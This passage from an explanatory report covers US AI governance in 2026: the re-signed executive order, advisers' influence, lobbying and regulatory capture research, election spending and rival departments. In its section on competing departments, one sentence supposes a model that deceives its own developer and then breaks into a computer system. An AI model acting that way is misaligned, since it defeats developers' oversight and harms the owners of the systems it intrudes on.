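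According to Politico's sources, Sacks told Trump that companies were already cooperating, and that reviews before release would slow innovation and help China. He also feared that a voluntary scheme would become mandatory. PJ Media's *At the Last Minute, Trump Pulls AI Executive Order* (2026), an opinion piece drawing on the Washington Post, adds that he warned of delays to small updates. The drafters disputed this, saying 90 days was a maximum and minor updates would not have to wait. If they didn't know about the call, they couldn't have answered Sacks during it.

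It is uncertain how much the call mattered. The Journal's account, published in September, relies on unnamed "people familiar with the matter", who said that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had told others that Sacks talked Trump out of signing. Politico's sources were also anonymous. Officials who had lost an argument might prefer to blame an outsider's call rather than the president's own opinion. Another anonymous source gave a simpler explanation in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), that Trump "just hates regulation". Four people also told Politico that several chief executives couldn't attend the ceremony at short notice. Press accounts of calls from Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg are even more doubtful. Musk said his conversation took place after the cancellation, and Meta said the same of Zuckerberg's, according to The Straits Times'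 *Who killed Trump's AI order?*.

Sacks did not respond to Politico's request for comment, but he has been much more open about his views on policy. On his podcast in May, he said that government approval before release was "solving a problem that didn't really exist", since companies were already keeping models like Mythos from the public. After Trump signed the later order, Sacks praised it for expressly ruling out new licences (NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight*, 2026). In an interview the following week, he said that the US was only six to nine months ahead of China, so "every month counts" (Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*).

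In the same interview he said Mythos was at the level of a cyber weapon. By the logic of opposed advisers, this was one of the most informative things he said, because it went against his leaning. He and the drafters largely agreed that such models were dangerous. They disagreed mainly about what future officials would do with a voluntary scheme, and knowing how AI works doesn't make anyone an expert on that.

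### What changed in the signed order

Trump signed a new version on 2 June, without a ceremony, Fortune (2026) reports. Wiles and Bessent had persuaded him, according to The Daily Beast's *Major White House Split Leaks as Aides Freak Out*, which summarises the Journal's story. The text that the White House issued is nearly the same as the leaked draft:

| | Leaked draft, May | Signed order, 2 June |
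|---|---|---|
| Voluntary government access before trusted partners receive a model | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Who decides which models qualify | Director of the NSA | Director of the NSA |
| Commerce Department's part in consultation | Through the director of NIST | Through the secretary of commerce, acting through the director of NIST |
| Mandatory licences or clearance | Not authorised | Not authorised, in identical words |

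Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026) cites an Axios source who credits Sacks and a White House economic official with the shorter period, the voluntary framework and the clause against licensing. The last two were already in the May draft, so Sacks didn't win them by stopping the signature, though he may have argued for them during the negotiations. In BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance who now works for a lobbying firm, calls the result a minor win for the industry. He thinks Sacks won on timing but lost overall, because Trump signed "practically the same document."

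That seems right as far as the text goes. Both periods were maximums in a voluntary scheme, so a developer could have offered a single day under either version. The shorter maximum could still matter in practice if companies felt pressure to offer all of it. Thirty days is also between the 14 that some companies wanted and the 90 in the draft, and neither version includes a technical reason for its number. The 30-day figure looks more like a compromise than an estimate of how long testing a model takes.

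### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

In the autumn of 1949, President Truman received written expert advice on a much larger question, whether to begin a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb, a weapon that could be hundreds of times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb in August. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that ran the American nuclear programme, put the question to its General Advisory Committee. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, chaired the committee, and its other members included Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, both Nobel laureates in physics.

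The eight members who attended the October meeting unanimously opposed a crash programme. Six of them thought the US should never build the weapon, which they feared could become "a weapon of genocide". Fermi and Rabi wanted the US to invite other countries to join it in renouncing the bomb. But the committee also reported that a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. This honest estimate weakened the committee's case, because if the weapon would probably work, the Soviet Union might build it too.

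Three of the five commissioners sided with the scientists, but the military chiefs, the physicist Edward Teller and the senator who chaired Congress's atomic energy committee all pressed for the bomb. Truman asked Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson and David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, for a joint recommendation. They met him for about seven minutes on 31 January 1950. Lilienthal had signed the recommendation to proceed, but he began to explain his reservations. According to one official's later account, Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb and, when his advisers said yes, replied that the US had no choice.

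Truman accepted the scientists' view that the bomb was probably feasible, but he disagreed with them about whether to build it. That was his decision to make, since the committee had no special knowledge of how Stalin would respond to American restraint. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, later wrote that Stalin would have taken such restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. The technical estimate held up well. Teller's original design proved unworkable, but he and Stanislaw Ulam found another in 1951, and the US tested it in November 1952.

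The weakest part of the process was its treatment of Fermi and Rabi's proposal that the US and the Soviet Union both renounce the bomb. Truman heard the cases for and against building it, but officials gave this third option far less attention than the bomb itself and did little to develop it. Experts could have studied the questions it raised, such as whether the US would detect a Soviet test.

### Advisers whose support the executive needs

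Crawford and Sobel's adviser has influence only because of what he knows. Elizabeth Saunders describes another source of influence in *The Insiders' Game* (2024), a study of American decisions about war from the early Cold War to Afghanistan. She argues that presidents bargain with three groups of elites: advisers, legislators and military leaders. Most voters don't follow foreign policy closely, but they notice a problem when prominent insiders object in public. A president therefore has reason to win these insiders' support, for example by adjusting the policy.

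Pressure from elites can push policy away from what either the president or the public wants. For instance, a Democratic president with a dovish reputation may keep fighting a war he doubts because he needs the support of hawks. Saunders also describes elites turning against a war and forcing a president to change course, so the pressure doesn't always favour escalation.

Her evidence comes from detailed histories of particular decisions, including records of what presidents and their aides feared at the time. This is better evidence than timing alone, but presidents choose many of their advisers, so a president who follows one may have appointed someone who already agreed with him. Decisions about AI also differ from decisions about war, in part because private companies hold most of the expertise and can act without the president.

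Still, the bargaining she describes fits the June order at least as well as the idea that Trump lacked information. His chief of staff and treasury secretary wanted an order, influential people in the industry wanted a shorter review, and he signed a text that gave each side something. If that is what happened, a better briefing would have changed little. Truman faced a similar situation in January 1950, when refusing would have set him against the military chiefs and a powerful senator.

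### Organising the disagreement

Better procedures can still help an executive who wants to hear the truth. Alexander George, a political scientist, proposed one called multiple advocacy in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972). Supporters of each serious option argue their case before the president, who then decides.

George recognised that open debate can favour whoever has the most staff or the best access, so he set three conditions. The advocates need roughly comparable knowledge, resources and standing, the president or a senior aide must supervise the debate, and the participants need enough time to answer one another. He wanted a custodian, an official who would strengthen the weaker side and bring in missing options without pushing a policy of his own. In 1949, a custodian might have asked someone to develop Fermi and Rabi's proposal in detail.

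The May order had already been debated for months, with industry taking part. In *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026), law professors Frazier and Rozenshtein complain that the White House had no reliable process for settling disagreements about AI. It had a process for writing the order, but nothing prevented one participant from privately reopening the question at the end. As chief of staff, Wiles was best placed to safeguard that process, but the call surprised her.

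George supported his method with historical cases, and there is little systematic evidence about how often it leads to better decisions. The method takes time and can leave an executive well informed but undecided. In November 2026 the White House ordered the Commerce Department to stop Chinese companies from using American AI chips remotely. Within hours Trump told reporters that he understood "both sides" and would still make a decision, according to *Nvidia turmoil exposes growing rift inside Trump's White House* (Waldvogel, Cook and Lerman, 2026).

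Written dissent is an easier safeguard. If an adviser must put his objection in writing before the decision, the people he disagrees with can check it. They could easily have checked the claim about small updates against the draft, which did not require anything to be held back. A written objection also lets others compare his predictions with the outcome, which gives him a reason to be careful. But others can also use the record against him. When the Atomic Energy Commission brought its case against Oppenheimer's security clearance in 1953, its charges included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. He lost the clearance the following year. An adviser who has seen that happen may keep his doubts to himself, which is one reason projects need protected channels for dissent.

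Independent technical staff address the problem more directly because they reduce what only the adviser knows, and they can be useful without matching a company's best researchers. In the earlier example, the executive chooses a point between 0 and 1. If she has unbiased staff who can tell her only whether the right point is in the upper or lower half, her expected loss with their help alone is 0.021, compared with 0.031 when she relies on the fully informed but biased adviser. If she listens to both the staff and the adviser, it falls to 0.015.

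Advisers need to be independent and to have access to the model. NIST's testing centre could do this work for the president, but its access to models is voluntary and its independence from the White House is in doubt. Staff who work for the head of safety may have a similar problem inside a company.

A rule about who is heard last would have had the most direct effect on 21 May. Frazier and Rozenshtein describe a policy "dependent on whomever the president happened to talk to last". Such a rule could require anyone who raises a new objection after the review has closed to do so in front of the people who wrote the proposal, or to give them a day to reply. Banning late objections would be worse, since somebody may discover a real danger on the morning of a release. The rule should also leave an executive free to pause at once.

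A company's board could impose such a rule on its chief executive and check the minutes to see whether she followed it. Nobody can do this with a president, who may take a call from anyone he likes. Even an ideal custodian would depend on the president's willingness to tell a caller that he wanted to hear the other side.

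## Lobbyists and conflicts of interest

Many people who try to reach a president or legislator represent an organisation with something to gain. Lobbying is any attempt to influence a public decision on behalf of such an organisation. It is legal, and charities, unions and universities do it as well as companies.

In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) say regulatory capture occurs when a policy goes against the public interest because industry influenced the policymakers. A bad rule that officials write without industry influence is therefore not capture, and neither is a good rule that a company persuades them to adopt. In the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 account, established firms obtain strict rules that keep out new competitors. But companies can also capture policy by getting weak rules, or none.

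### Four channels of influence

| Channel | What goes in | What may come out | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access | Meetings, calls and dinners | A provision that officials add, drop or delay | Calendars, visitor logs, successive drafts |
| Campaign money | Donations and advertising | Access to the winners, and caution among legislators who fear opposition | Election filings, and votes before and after |
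| Supplied expertise | Data, draft text, technical staff | Rules based on a company's own measures | Cited sources, copied wording, independent tests |
| Movement of people | Industry jobs for officials, and government posts for industry staff | Contacts and shared assumptions | Employment records, and decisions officials made before leaving |

Direct access to officials is the hardest form of influence to trace. American law requires people to register as lobbyists only if, among other conditions, they spend at least a fifth of their time for a client on lobbying, so a chief executive who phones the president twice a year doesn't have to register. Companies report their lobbying spending each quarter and list the subjects and government bodies they lobbied, but they don't have to name the officials they met. As Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA*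 (2026) points out, a filing that lists a bill doesn't show whether the company supported it.

Campaign donations can help people get meetings with senior congressional officials. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman tested this in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016). A political group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings, and the researchers randomly chose which offices to tell that the attendees were donors. Senior officials took part three to four times as often when their offices were told. The experiment didn't test whether the meetings changed any votes.

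Influence through expertise is harder to judge because officials often need that expertise. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to fight over technical details, where they know more than anyone else and can produce more statistics. They can also withhold what they know. Even when a rule contains a company's wording, the regulator may have copied it because it was accurate.

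People who move between government and industry take both knowledge and contacts with them. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) separates the two by following former Senate staff who became lobbyists. When the senator they had worked for left office, the revenue they brought in fell by 24 per cent. Their expertise had not changed, so their clients must have been paying partly for the connection.

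### Research on capture in AI policy

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 anonymous interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. They showed each interviewee a list of mechanisms of influence and asked which mattered most. Agenda-setting (influencing the problems and solutions that officials consider) came up in 15 interviews, and advocacy, such as private meetings, in 13. Influence through universities came up in ten, and the selective release of information in nine. Interviewees treated donations as important in only four interviews.

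Most interviewees worried about weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation against their competitors, as in Stigler's account. Most did not believe that industry had captured American AI policy. The sample was small and not random, and the interviews recorded what informed people believed before the industry began spending heavily on elections, so the study is more useful for identifying where capture might occur than for measuring it.

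In a newer study, *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues looked for such tactics in news articles about major international AI events. They identified 27 established patterns of corporate capture and compared them with the methods of tobacco, drug and oil companies, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. However, press reports that companies use a tactic don't show that the tactic changed a rule.

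*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, using a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than others, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. This suggests that companies were not overwhelming officials with technical material in these comments.

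The paper concludes that public comments alone are probably not how companies control the information regulators receive. But earlier research reviewed in the paper found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules, so they may need less evidence to get their way. Private meetings leave no comparable body of text to study.

### What the companies spend on lobbying

In the third quarter of 2026, Nvidia spent $2.15 million on federal lobbying, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Each sum was a company record. Nvidia reports under a different legal definition, so its figure isn't exactly comparable. Anthropic first registered to lobby in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023).

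Anthropic spent $3.53 million on US lobbying in the first half of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier. OpenAI spent $2.22 million, almost double its spending a year earlier, according to the same Financial Times figures, which are relayed in Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* (2026). An earlier report of the newspaper's findings, PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025), put OpenAI's spending in the first half of 2025 at $1.8 million, which would make its increase much smaller. Infobae reports that Nvidia's spending rose from $640,000 in 2024 to $6 million in 2025.

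Older technology companies still spend more on lobbying. Google regularly exceeds $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026). Anthropic's lobbying filing covered children's online safety, export controls and the electricity costs of data centres. OpenAI discussed cybersecurity tests for its most advanced models and protection from antitrust law when competitors share information.

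OpenAI and Anthropic together reported spending about $9.4 million on lobbying in the first nine months of 2026. The two main AI political groups spent more than twice that on a single congressional primary.

### The 2026 midterm elections

Much of the election money went through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, borrowed the cryptocurrency industry's approach of raising a very large fund, using it against candidates who favoured unwelcome regulation, and supporting allies in both parties. Public First supported candidates who wanted stricter rules. The figures below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a syndicated report from shortly after the November vote, when two of Leading the Future's races were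 still undecided.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter oversight |
| Backers include | The investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Primary of Alex Bores, New York | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

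Leading the Future has the better record of wins, but it backed many candidates in safe seats. If 40 of its 48 candidates each had a 95 per cent chance of winning and the other eight each had a 50 per cent chance, 42 would win on average even if its money had no effect.

The donors did worse in close races. The side that AI and cryptocurrency committees supported lost nine of the 12 competitive contests with a known result by the morning after the election (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*). But more than $64 million of the spending was cryptocurrency money for one Senate race in Ohio, so these results are a poor measure of how AI money alone performed. Leading the Future's clearest failure was in South Carolina, a heavily Republican state where it spent more than $4.1 million on a Republican who lost.

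Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, lost his primary in June even though Public First spent almost twice as much supporting him as Leading the Future spent opposing him, so spending alone does not explain the result. The $8 million campaign against him might still lead legislators elsewhere to drop their own AI bills. Election results would not show that effect, but researchers could look for it by comparing the number of AI bills before and after the campaign.

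After the Bores race, Brockman cancelled a planned second donation of $25 million because OpenAI's employees objected. The two largest AI networks put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general-election races, according to an analysis by The Intercept that HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) summarises. Leading the Future also has a nonprofit arm that can run issue advertisements without naming its donors, so even complete election filings would not show all of its influence.

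*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress and that voters' hostility to data centres contributed to some of their victories. That should make legislators more willing to regulate, but Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out that an AI law would need 60 votes in the Senate. It would also need the House and usually the president, whereas 41 senators could block it. The same amount of influence is therefore more effective when used to keep the existing rules than to change them.

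### The standards body that stalled

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a new body to test the most advanced AI models before release. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that polices Wall Street with industry funding and government oversight. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, AI companies would fund the body, but independent technical experts would form a majority of its board. Developers would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, leading models would have to pass them before deployment in the US. Start-ups and academic systems would be exempt.

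The heads of Microsoft and OpenAI welcomed the plan, and Elon Musk called it "a good starting point for discussions". Amodei agreed with its direction but wanted a federal agency with the legal power to block unsafe models.

By September, the administration had stopped developing its plan for an AI regulator after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang each spoke to Trump against it, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed in NDTV Profit's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang Convinced Trump Not To Set Up AI Regulator*. They were reportedly most concerned that a regulator would give more power to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Officials told AI executives that these calls to the president were making it hard to reach any agreement.

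The concern about favouritism is reasonable, because companies that pay for a regulator and supply much of its expertise could influence which tests it uses. One person whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said that a large company can get its existing practices written into regulation, so that only its competitors have to spend more to comply. Hassabis's independent majority would reduce that risk, but the experts might still depend on the leading companies for data.

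All three critics also had a stake in the outcome. Musk and Zuckerberg run companies whose models the body would test, and Huang sells chips to developers who might slow down if the tests found problems. All three could benefit from not having the body, even if it were fair. Huang said publicly that "we don't need new regulations", and Zuckerberg argued that each company could set a safe pace for itself, so they would probably have opposed a better-designed body too. Critics whose only objection was favouritism could have asked for a different board or different funding.

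The account of the calls relies on unnamed sources, and Trump, who already disliked regulation, might have dropped the plan without the calls. On 29 September the companies instead signed the voluntary White House Accord, which relies on internal controls, outside audits and supervision by each company's own board. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) cites a source who said that Zuckerberg had begun thinking about the idea at a state dinner the week before. If that is right, Zuckerberg, who had opposed the standards body, also helped to choose its replacement.

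### David Sacks and the rules for temporary officials

Some conflicts of interest arise inside the government. A special government employee is a temporary official who may work no more than 130 days in any 12 months. The status lets the government use people who wouldn't give up their careers for a public job, because they can keep their private employment and the income from it. The limit counts only days worked, so someone can hold such a post for much longer than 130 days.

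The main criminal statute on conflicts of interest, 18 U.S.C. § 208, forbids executive branch officials to take part personally and substantially in a particular matter that would affect their own finances, or those of close family or an outside employer. A rule aimed at one industry can count as a particular matter, but a policy that affects the public at large usually doesn't. Officials with a conflict can sell the asset, stay out of the matter or ask for a written waiver. The person who appointed them can normally grant a waiver only after finding that the interest is too small to be likely to affect the integrity of their work. Advisory committee members can also get a waiver if the need for their services outweighs the potential conflict.

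Sacks was a special government employee while he advised Trump on AI and cryptocurrency. He remained a partner at Craft Ventures, the investment firm he co-founded in 2017, according to The Straits Times' *White House AI czar David Sacks to step down*. The White House gave him waivers for both subjects. According to the cryptocurrency waiver, from March 2025, he and Craft had sold more than $200 million of digital-asset investments, of which $85 million was his. He also sold some, but not all, of his AI holdings. Protos' *Trump crypto czar David Sacks exits role after 130 days* reports that The New York Times later found he still had more than 400 investments in AI and cryptocurrency companies.

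Sacks disputed the Times' account, and his lawyers threatened legal action. His spokeswoman said that he had followed the rules, that government ethics officials had decided which kinds of AI company he had to divest from, and that public service had cost him money. Outsiders can't judge whether his remaining interest was small without knowing the value of each holding, because in a tally of companies, a tiny share in a software firm that uses AI counts as much as a large share in a developer.

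Selling shares also doesn't remove every incentive, because a partner who expects to return to an investment firm can still benefit from policies that make its future investments more valuable. Sacks's 130 days had run out by the time he called Trump about the May order, but he still had financial ties to a firm with large stakes in AI, according to The Daily Beast.

Another possible link is Innovation Council Action, a group that campaigns against AI regulation. Hashim (2026), in *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm*, found that two of its three directors are senior executives at Craft. Craft replied that it is not a donor to the group or involved with it, and that employees may serve on nonprofit boards in a personal capacity. The group had promised to spend $100 million on the midterms, but Hashim found no sign that it did.

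None of this shows that Sacks gave advice he didn't believe. He has accused the other side of "capture", warning that AI companies want the government to coordinate a slowdown for their own benefit. According to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, he wrote that companies that want to slow down should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". The former staffer whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said of universities that companies can support people who already agree with them instead of paying anyone to change their mind. A government that recruits from the industry may likewise get sincere advisers who share its assumptions, and ethics rules about shareholdings would not reveal that.

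### The defence of lobbying

Officials might well make worse decisions if companies couldn't talk to them. Developers know things about their models that nobody else does, such as which tests are practical and how long they take. Crawford and Sobel's model suggests that even a biased adviser is usually better than none, and Krishna and Morgan found that adding a second with the opposite bias helps further. AI companies often disagree, which gives them a reason to expose each other's exaggerations. Google and OpenAI wanted a standards body that Meta and Nvidia opposed, and OpenAI's president and Anthropic paid for opposite sides of the Bores primary.

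This protection disappears when the companies agree. Officials may then hear the same bias several times and mistake it for independent confirmation. One interviewee told Wei and colleagues that the impression of an industry consensus was "by far the biggest channel of influence".

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that in recent decades technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. It argues that many other groups, including lawyers, teachers, healthcare companies and the media, could try to influence an AI regulator to serve their own interests. Excluding AI companies would therefore not make the regulator neutral.

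Some of the industry's money supports regulation. Anthropic spent more on lobbying than OpenAI, and Public First outspent Leading the Future. Safety groups have lobbied too, and some companies have backed state laws. But this support can be self-interested, because a company may benefit from a rule that it already satisfies and its rivals don't. Wei and colleagues also cite reports that many companies are much less supportive in private than in public. A company gives better evidence of sincerity when it supports a rule that would delay its own products.

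### Telling persuasion from capture

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has argued that a rule matching a company's wishes doesn't prove regulatory capture. The company may have been right. A better test is whether officials respond to the quality of an argument or to the person making it.

Suppose companies make 100 requests to an agency, and independent engineers later judge that half were well founded. If the agency granted 40 of the 50 good requests and 5 of the 50 bad ones, evidence seems to have influenced its decisions. If it granted 40 good and 35 bad, evidence made little difference. It would be even more worrying if the bad requests it granted came mainly from large donors or from companies that had recently hired the agency's staff.

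This test needs records that mostly aren't public. These include the dates and subjects of senior officials' contacts with companies, even phone calls from chief executives, and successive drafts with the reasons for each change. Independent experts would also have to check the technical claims.

In the case of the standards body, persuasion would be a more plausible explanation if officials had examined the claim of favouritism, heard Hassabis's reply and concluded that no change to the board could solve the problem. Improper influence would be more plausible if nobody had checked the claim, or if officials had ignored it when smaller developers made it.

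Regulatory capture requires harm to the public interest, and experts disagree about what the public interest is. Wei and colleagues' interviewees named 14 different goals that AI regulation should achieve. Good records could show that three chief executives had more influence than their evidence justified, but people could still disagree about whether the country needed the body the executives opposed.

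## Rival departments inside a government

The chief executives who opposed the standards body were lobbying a divided government. Curi (2026), in *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*, reported that officials were still debating the idea in early September, while David Sacks told ministers from the G20 group of large economies that he opposed any new regulator. Departments have their own missions, budgets and allies, and the outcome of such a debate can depend on which department has the right to write the rule, run the test or see the results.

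### Policy as a bargain

*Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1969), by the political scientist Graham Allison, argues that many government actions result from bargaining among officials who each hold part of the power, though people usually explain them as if one person had weighed the options and picked the best. Allison called this bargaining bureaucratic politics. Explaining a decision requires knowing who took part, what each of them wanted, what each could withhold, and what procedure combined their views. An official's job strongly influences what he wants, and the result may be something that no official involved would have chosen alone.

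His article describes how the US found Soviet missiles in Cuba in October 1962. On 4 October an intelligence committee decided to send a U-2 spy plane over the west of the island, but the successful flight took place ten days later. The State Department pressed for less risky methods, such as drones. The Air Force said that a pilot who might be shot down should be an officer in uniform, and the CIA replied that gathering intelligence was its job. (Later research by Max Holland put more of the blame on limits that senior officials had set on flights in September.)

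Stephen Krasner gave the main objection in *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972). A president appoints the heads of departments, decides whom to consult and can overrule any of them, so their quarrels matter mostly on questions he neglects. Allison had written that American missiles were still in Turkey in 1962 because the State Department had not carried out President Kennedy's wish to remove them. Krasner thought Kennedy could have had them removed if he had made it a priority. He also worried that presidents could use Allison's theory as an excuse, since voters can't blame anyone for a policy nobody chose.

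Krasner's objection explains the direction of American AI policy in 2026 better than it explains the details. Scott Kupor of the Super Intelligence Force told Curi that there was "no daylight between the president and anyone else" about the need to win. But that aim doesn't determine which office tests a model, what it tests for or who sees the results. No president has time to care about every such question, and some of them matter a lot for safety.

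### How departments compete

Departments tend to report the dangers they are responsible for. Bessent, at the Treasury, worried about attacks on banks. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, has concentrated on stopping Chinese developers from training their models on the outputs of American ones, according to a WIRED article relayed by Shorouk News. Both concerns may be justified, but a danger outside every department's mission may get little attention. For example, no department is clearly responsible for a model that deceives its own developer until the model breaks into a computer system.

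A department can also delay what it dislikes, for example by asking for another study or taking weeks to comment on a draft. Outsiders can rarely tell this from diligence, so the tactic is safe for the department and hard to document.

The struggle over territory is easier to see, especially at the Commerce Department's small testing centre. Around April 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, to help manage the centre. In October the White House was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to work under the two men, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays The Information. An anonymous White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with Commerce, while an anonymous Commerce official pointed to Lutnick's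 earlier invitation. Each account made the official's own side look cooperative. The former officials who spoke to the Associated Press in November described only an informal reporting line, so it isn't clear whether the formal move took place.

At the G20 meeting, the two offices also seemed to compete for the industry's attention. Kratsios ran the first day, with Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg appearing by video. Lutnick ran the second and stressed that his guests, who included Jensen Huang and Sam Altman, would come in person. One of Curi's sources dismissed Kratsios's office as "thinkers" without Commerce's regulatory powers. A White House spokesperson called the story of a rift "fake news".

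### Who wanted what in 2026

A senior official told WIRED in July that the debate over AI had about ten sides, not two. The table draws on the WIRED article; reports by Curi; The Daily Beast's *Secret White House Rift Leaks After Trump’s Sudden U-Turn*, which relays Politico's reporting from May; and Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

| Office | Source of influence | Reported position |
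|---|---|---|
| Treasury (Scott Bessent) | A leading role under the June executive order | Favours some oversight |
| White House chief of staff (Susie Wiles) | Daily access to the president | Favours some oversight |
| National cyber director (Sean Cairncross) | Policy on AI threats to national security | Helped write the June order; strict towards Chinese developers |
| Commerce (Howard Lutnick) | Export controls and model reviews | In between |
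| Pentagon (Pete Hegseth, Emil Michael) | Military contracts | Accounts conflict |
| David Sacks | Direct contact with the president | Opposes new regulation |
| Director of national intelligence (Jay Clayton) | Chairs the president's task force | Opposes a pause; prefers existing laws |

Anonymous colleagues, who may be rivals, described most of these positions. The Daily Beast describes Wiles as undecided, but one of its sources called her "a bit more hawkish than middle of the road".

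The accounts conflict most over Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. In May, officials described him and Hegseth as hawks who feared that lax rules would let China exploit American AI, and one said Hegseth thought the planned executive order was too weak. In October, Curi grouped Michael with Sacks as wary of slowing development. Michael may have changed his mind, but the two descriptions are compatible, because an official can want to keep models away from China and still want American companies to build them quickly. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is consistent with both aims, since the department wanted more control over a supplier and fewer limits on its own use of the model.

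Lutnick is also hard to classify as simply for or against restricting AI models. His department cut off foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5, the strictest action the government took against a model in 2026. According to Shorouk News, he also looked for ways to encourage American companies to publish their models' weights, to compete with Chinese developers that do so. During the negotiations over Fable, the testing centre's staff spent weeks with Anthropic's engineers working out safeguards strong enough to allow the model's return. The centre's director, Chris Fall, resigned abruptly soon afterwards.

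### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump tried to bring these offices together on 4 October 2026, when he announced the Super Intelligence Force. Its name comes from his decision five days earlier that the government should call AI "super intelligence". Its chair, Jay Clayton, oversees the American intelligence agencies. During Trump's first term, he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. Trump also gave him Sacks's former title of "AI czar".

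Reports of the membership differ. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists Clayton, Michael, Kupor and Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) adds Vice President JD Vance and Bessent. The longest list, which Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* attributes to the Wall Street Journal, also includes Hegseth and Wiles, with Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as outside participants. These accounts are consistent if the first four lead a larger group. None of them names Lutnick, whose department runs the model reviews, but he may still be a member because even the longest list is incomplete.

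The Force reports to Trump and Wiles. If the longest list of its members is right, Wiles will receive the findings of a group she belongs to, and Clayton has to coordinate a vice president who outranks him.

Under its charter, as the Journal describes it, the Force is to review the risks of AI and how companies report hacks and other incidents to the government. It should then recommend how to improve the federal response using existing legal powers, while preventing overregulation. Officials expect companies to remain the main managers of risk. The Force has 120 days to report, until about 1 February 2027, but the White House can extend its work or transfer it to an agency.

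Published accounts of the Super Intelligence Force mention no budget and no power to give orders to a department or company. Its legal basis is uncertain because the accounts differ. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* says that Trump's executive order of 29 September directed the Force's creation. Gulf News' *Trump unveils 'Super Intelligence Force' as US races ahead in AI* describes an order about terminology and a new legal definition, and treats the Force as a separate announcement.

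### The Justice Department's task force

The Justice Department has its own Super Intelligence Task Force, which Attorney General Todd Blanche set up in a memorandum dated 13 October and announced on 5 November. It coordinates criminal and civil cases involving AI, sorts out overlapping investigations and acts as the department's main contact with Clayton's Force, according to MeriTalk's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Enforcement Task Force*. Two senior Justice officials, Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss, chair it, and its members come from the FBI, the national security and antitrust divisions and other parts of the department.

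When the task force asks, prosecutors should notify it before they open an AI investigation and again before they bring charges or settle. They can skip this in an emergency. Blanche's memorandum says the process should not slow cases, but The National Law Review expects that notification will tend to slow them even without a formal right of approval. It also notes that defence lawyers gain another office to approach. A company that can't persuade the local prosecutor might try the task force in Washington.

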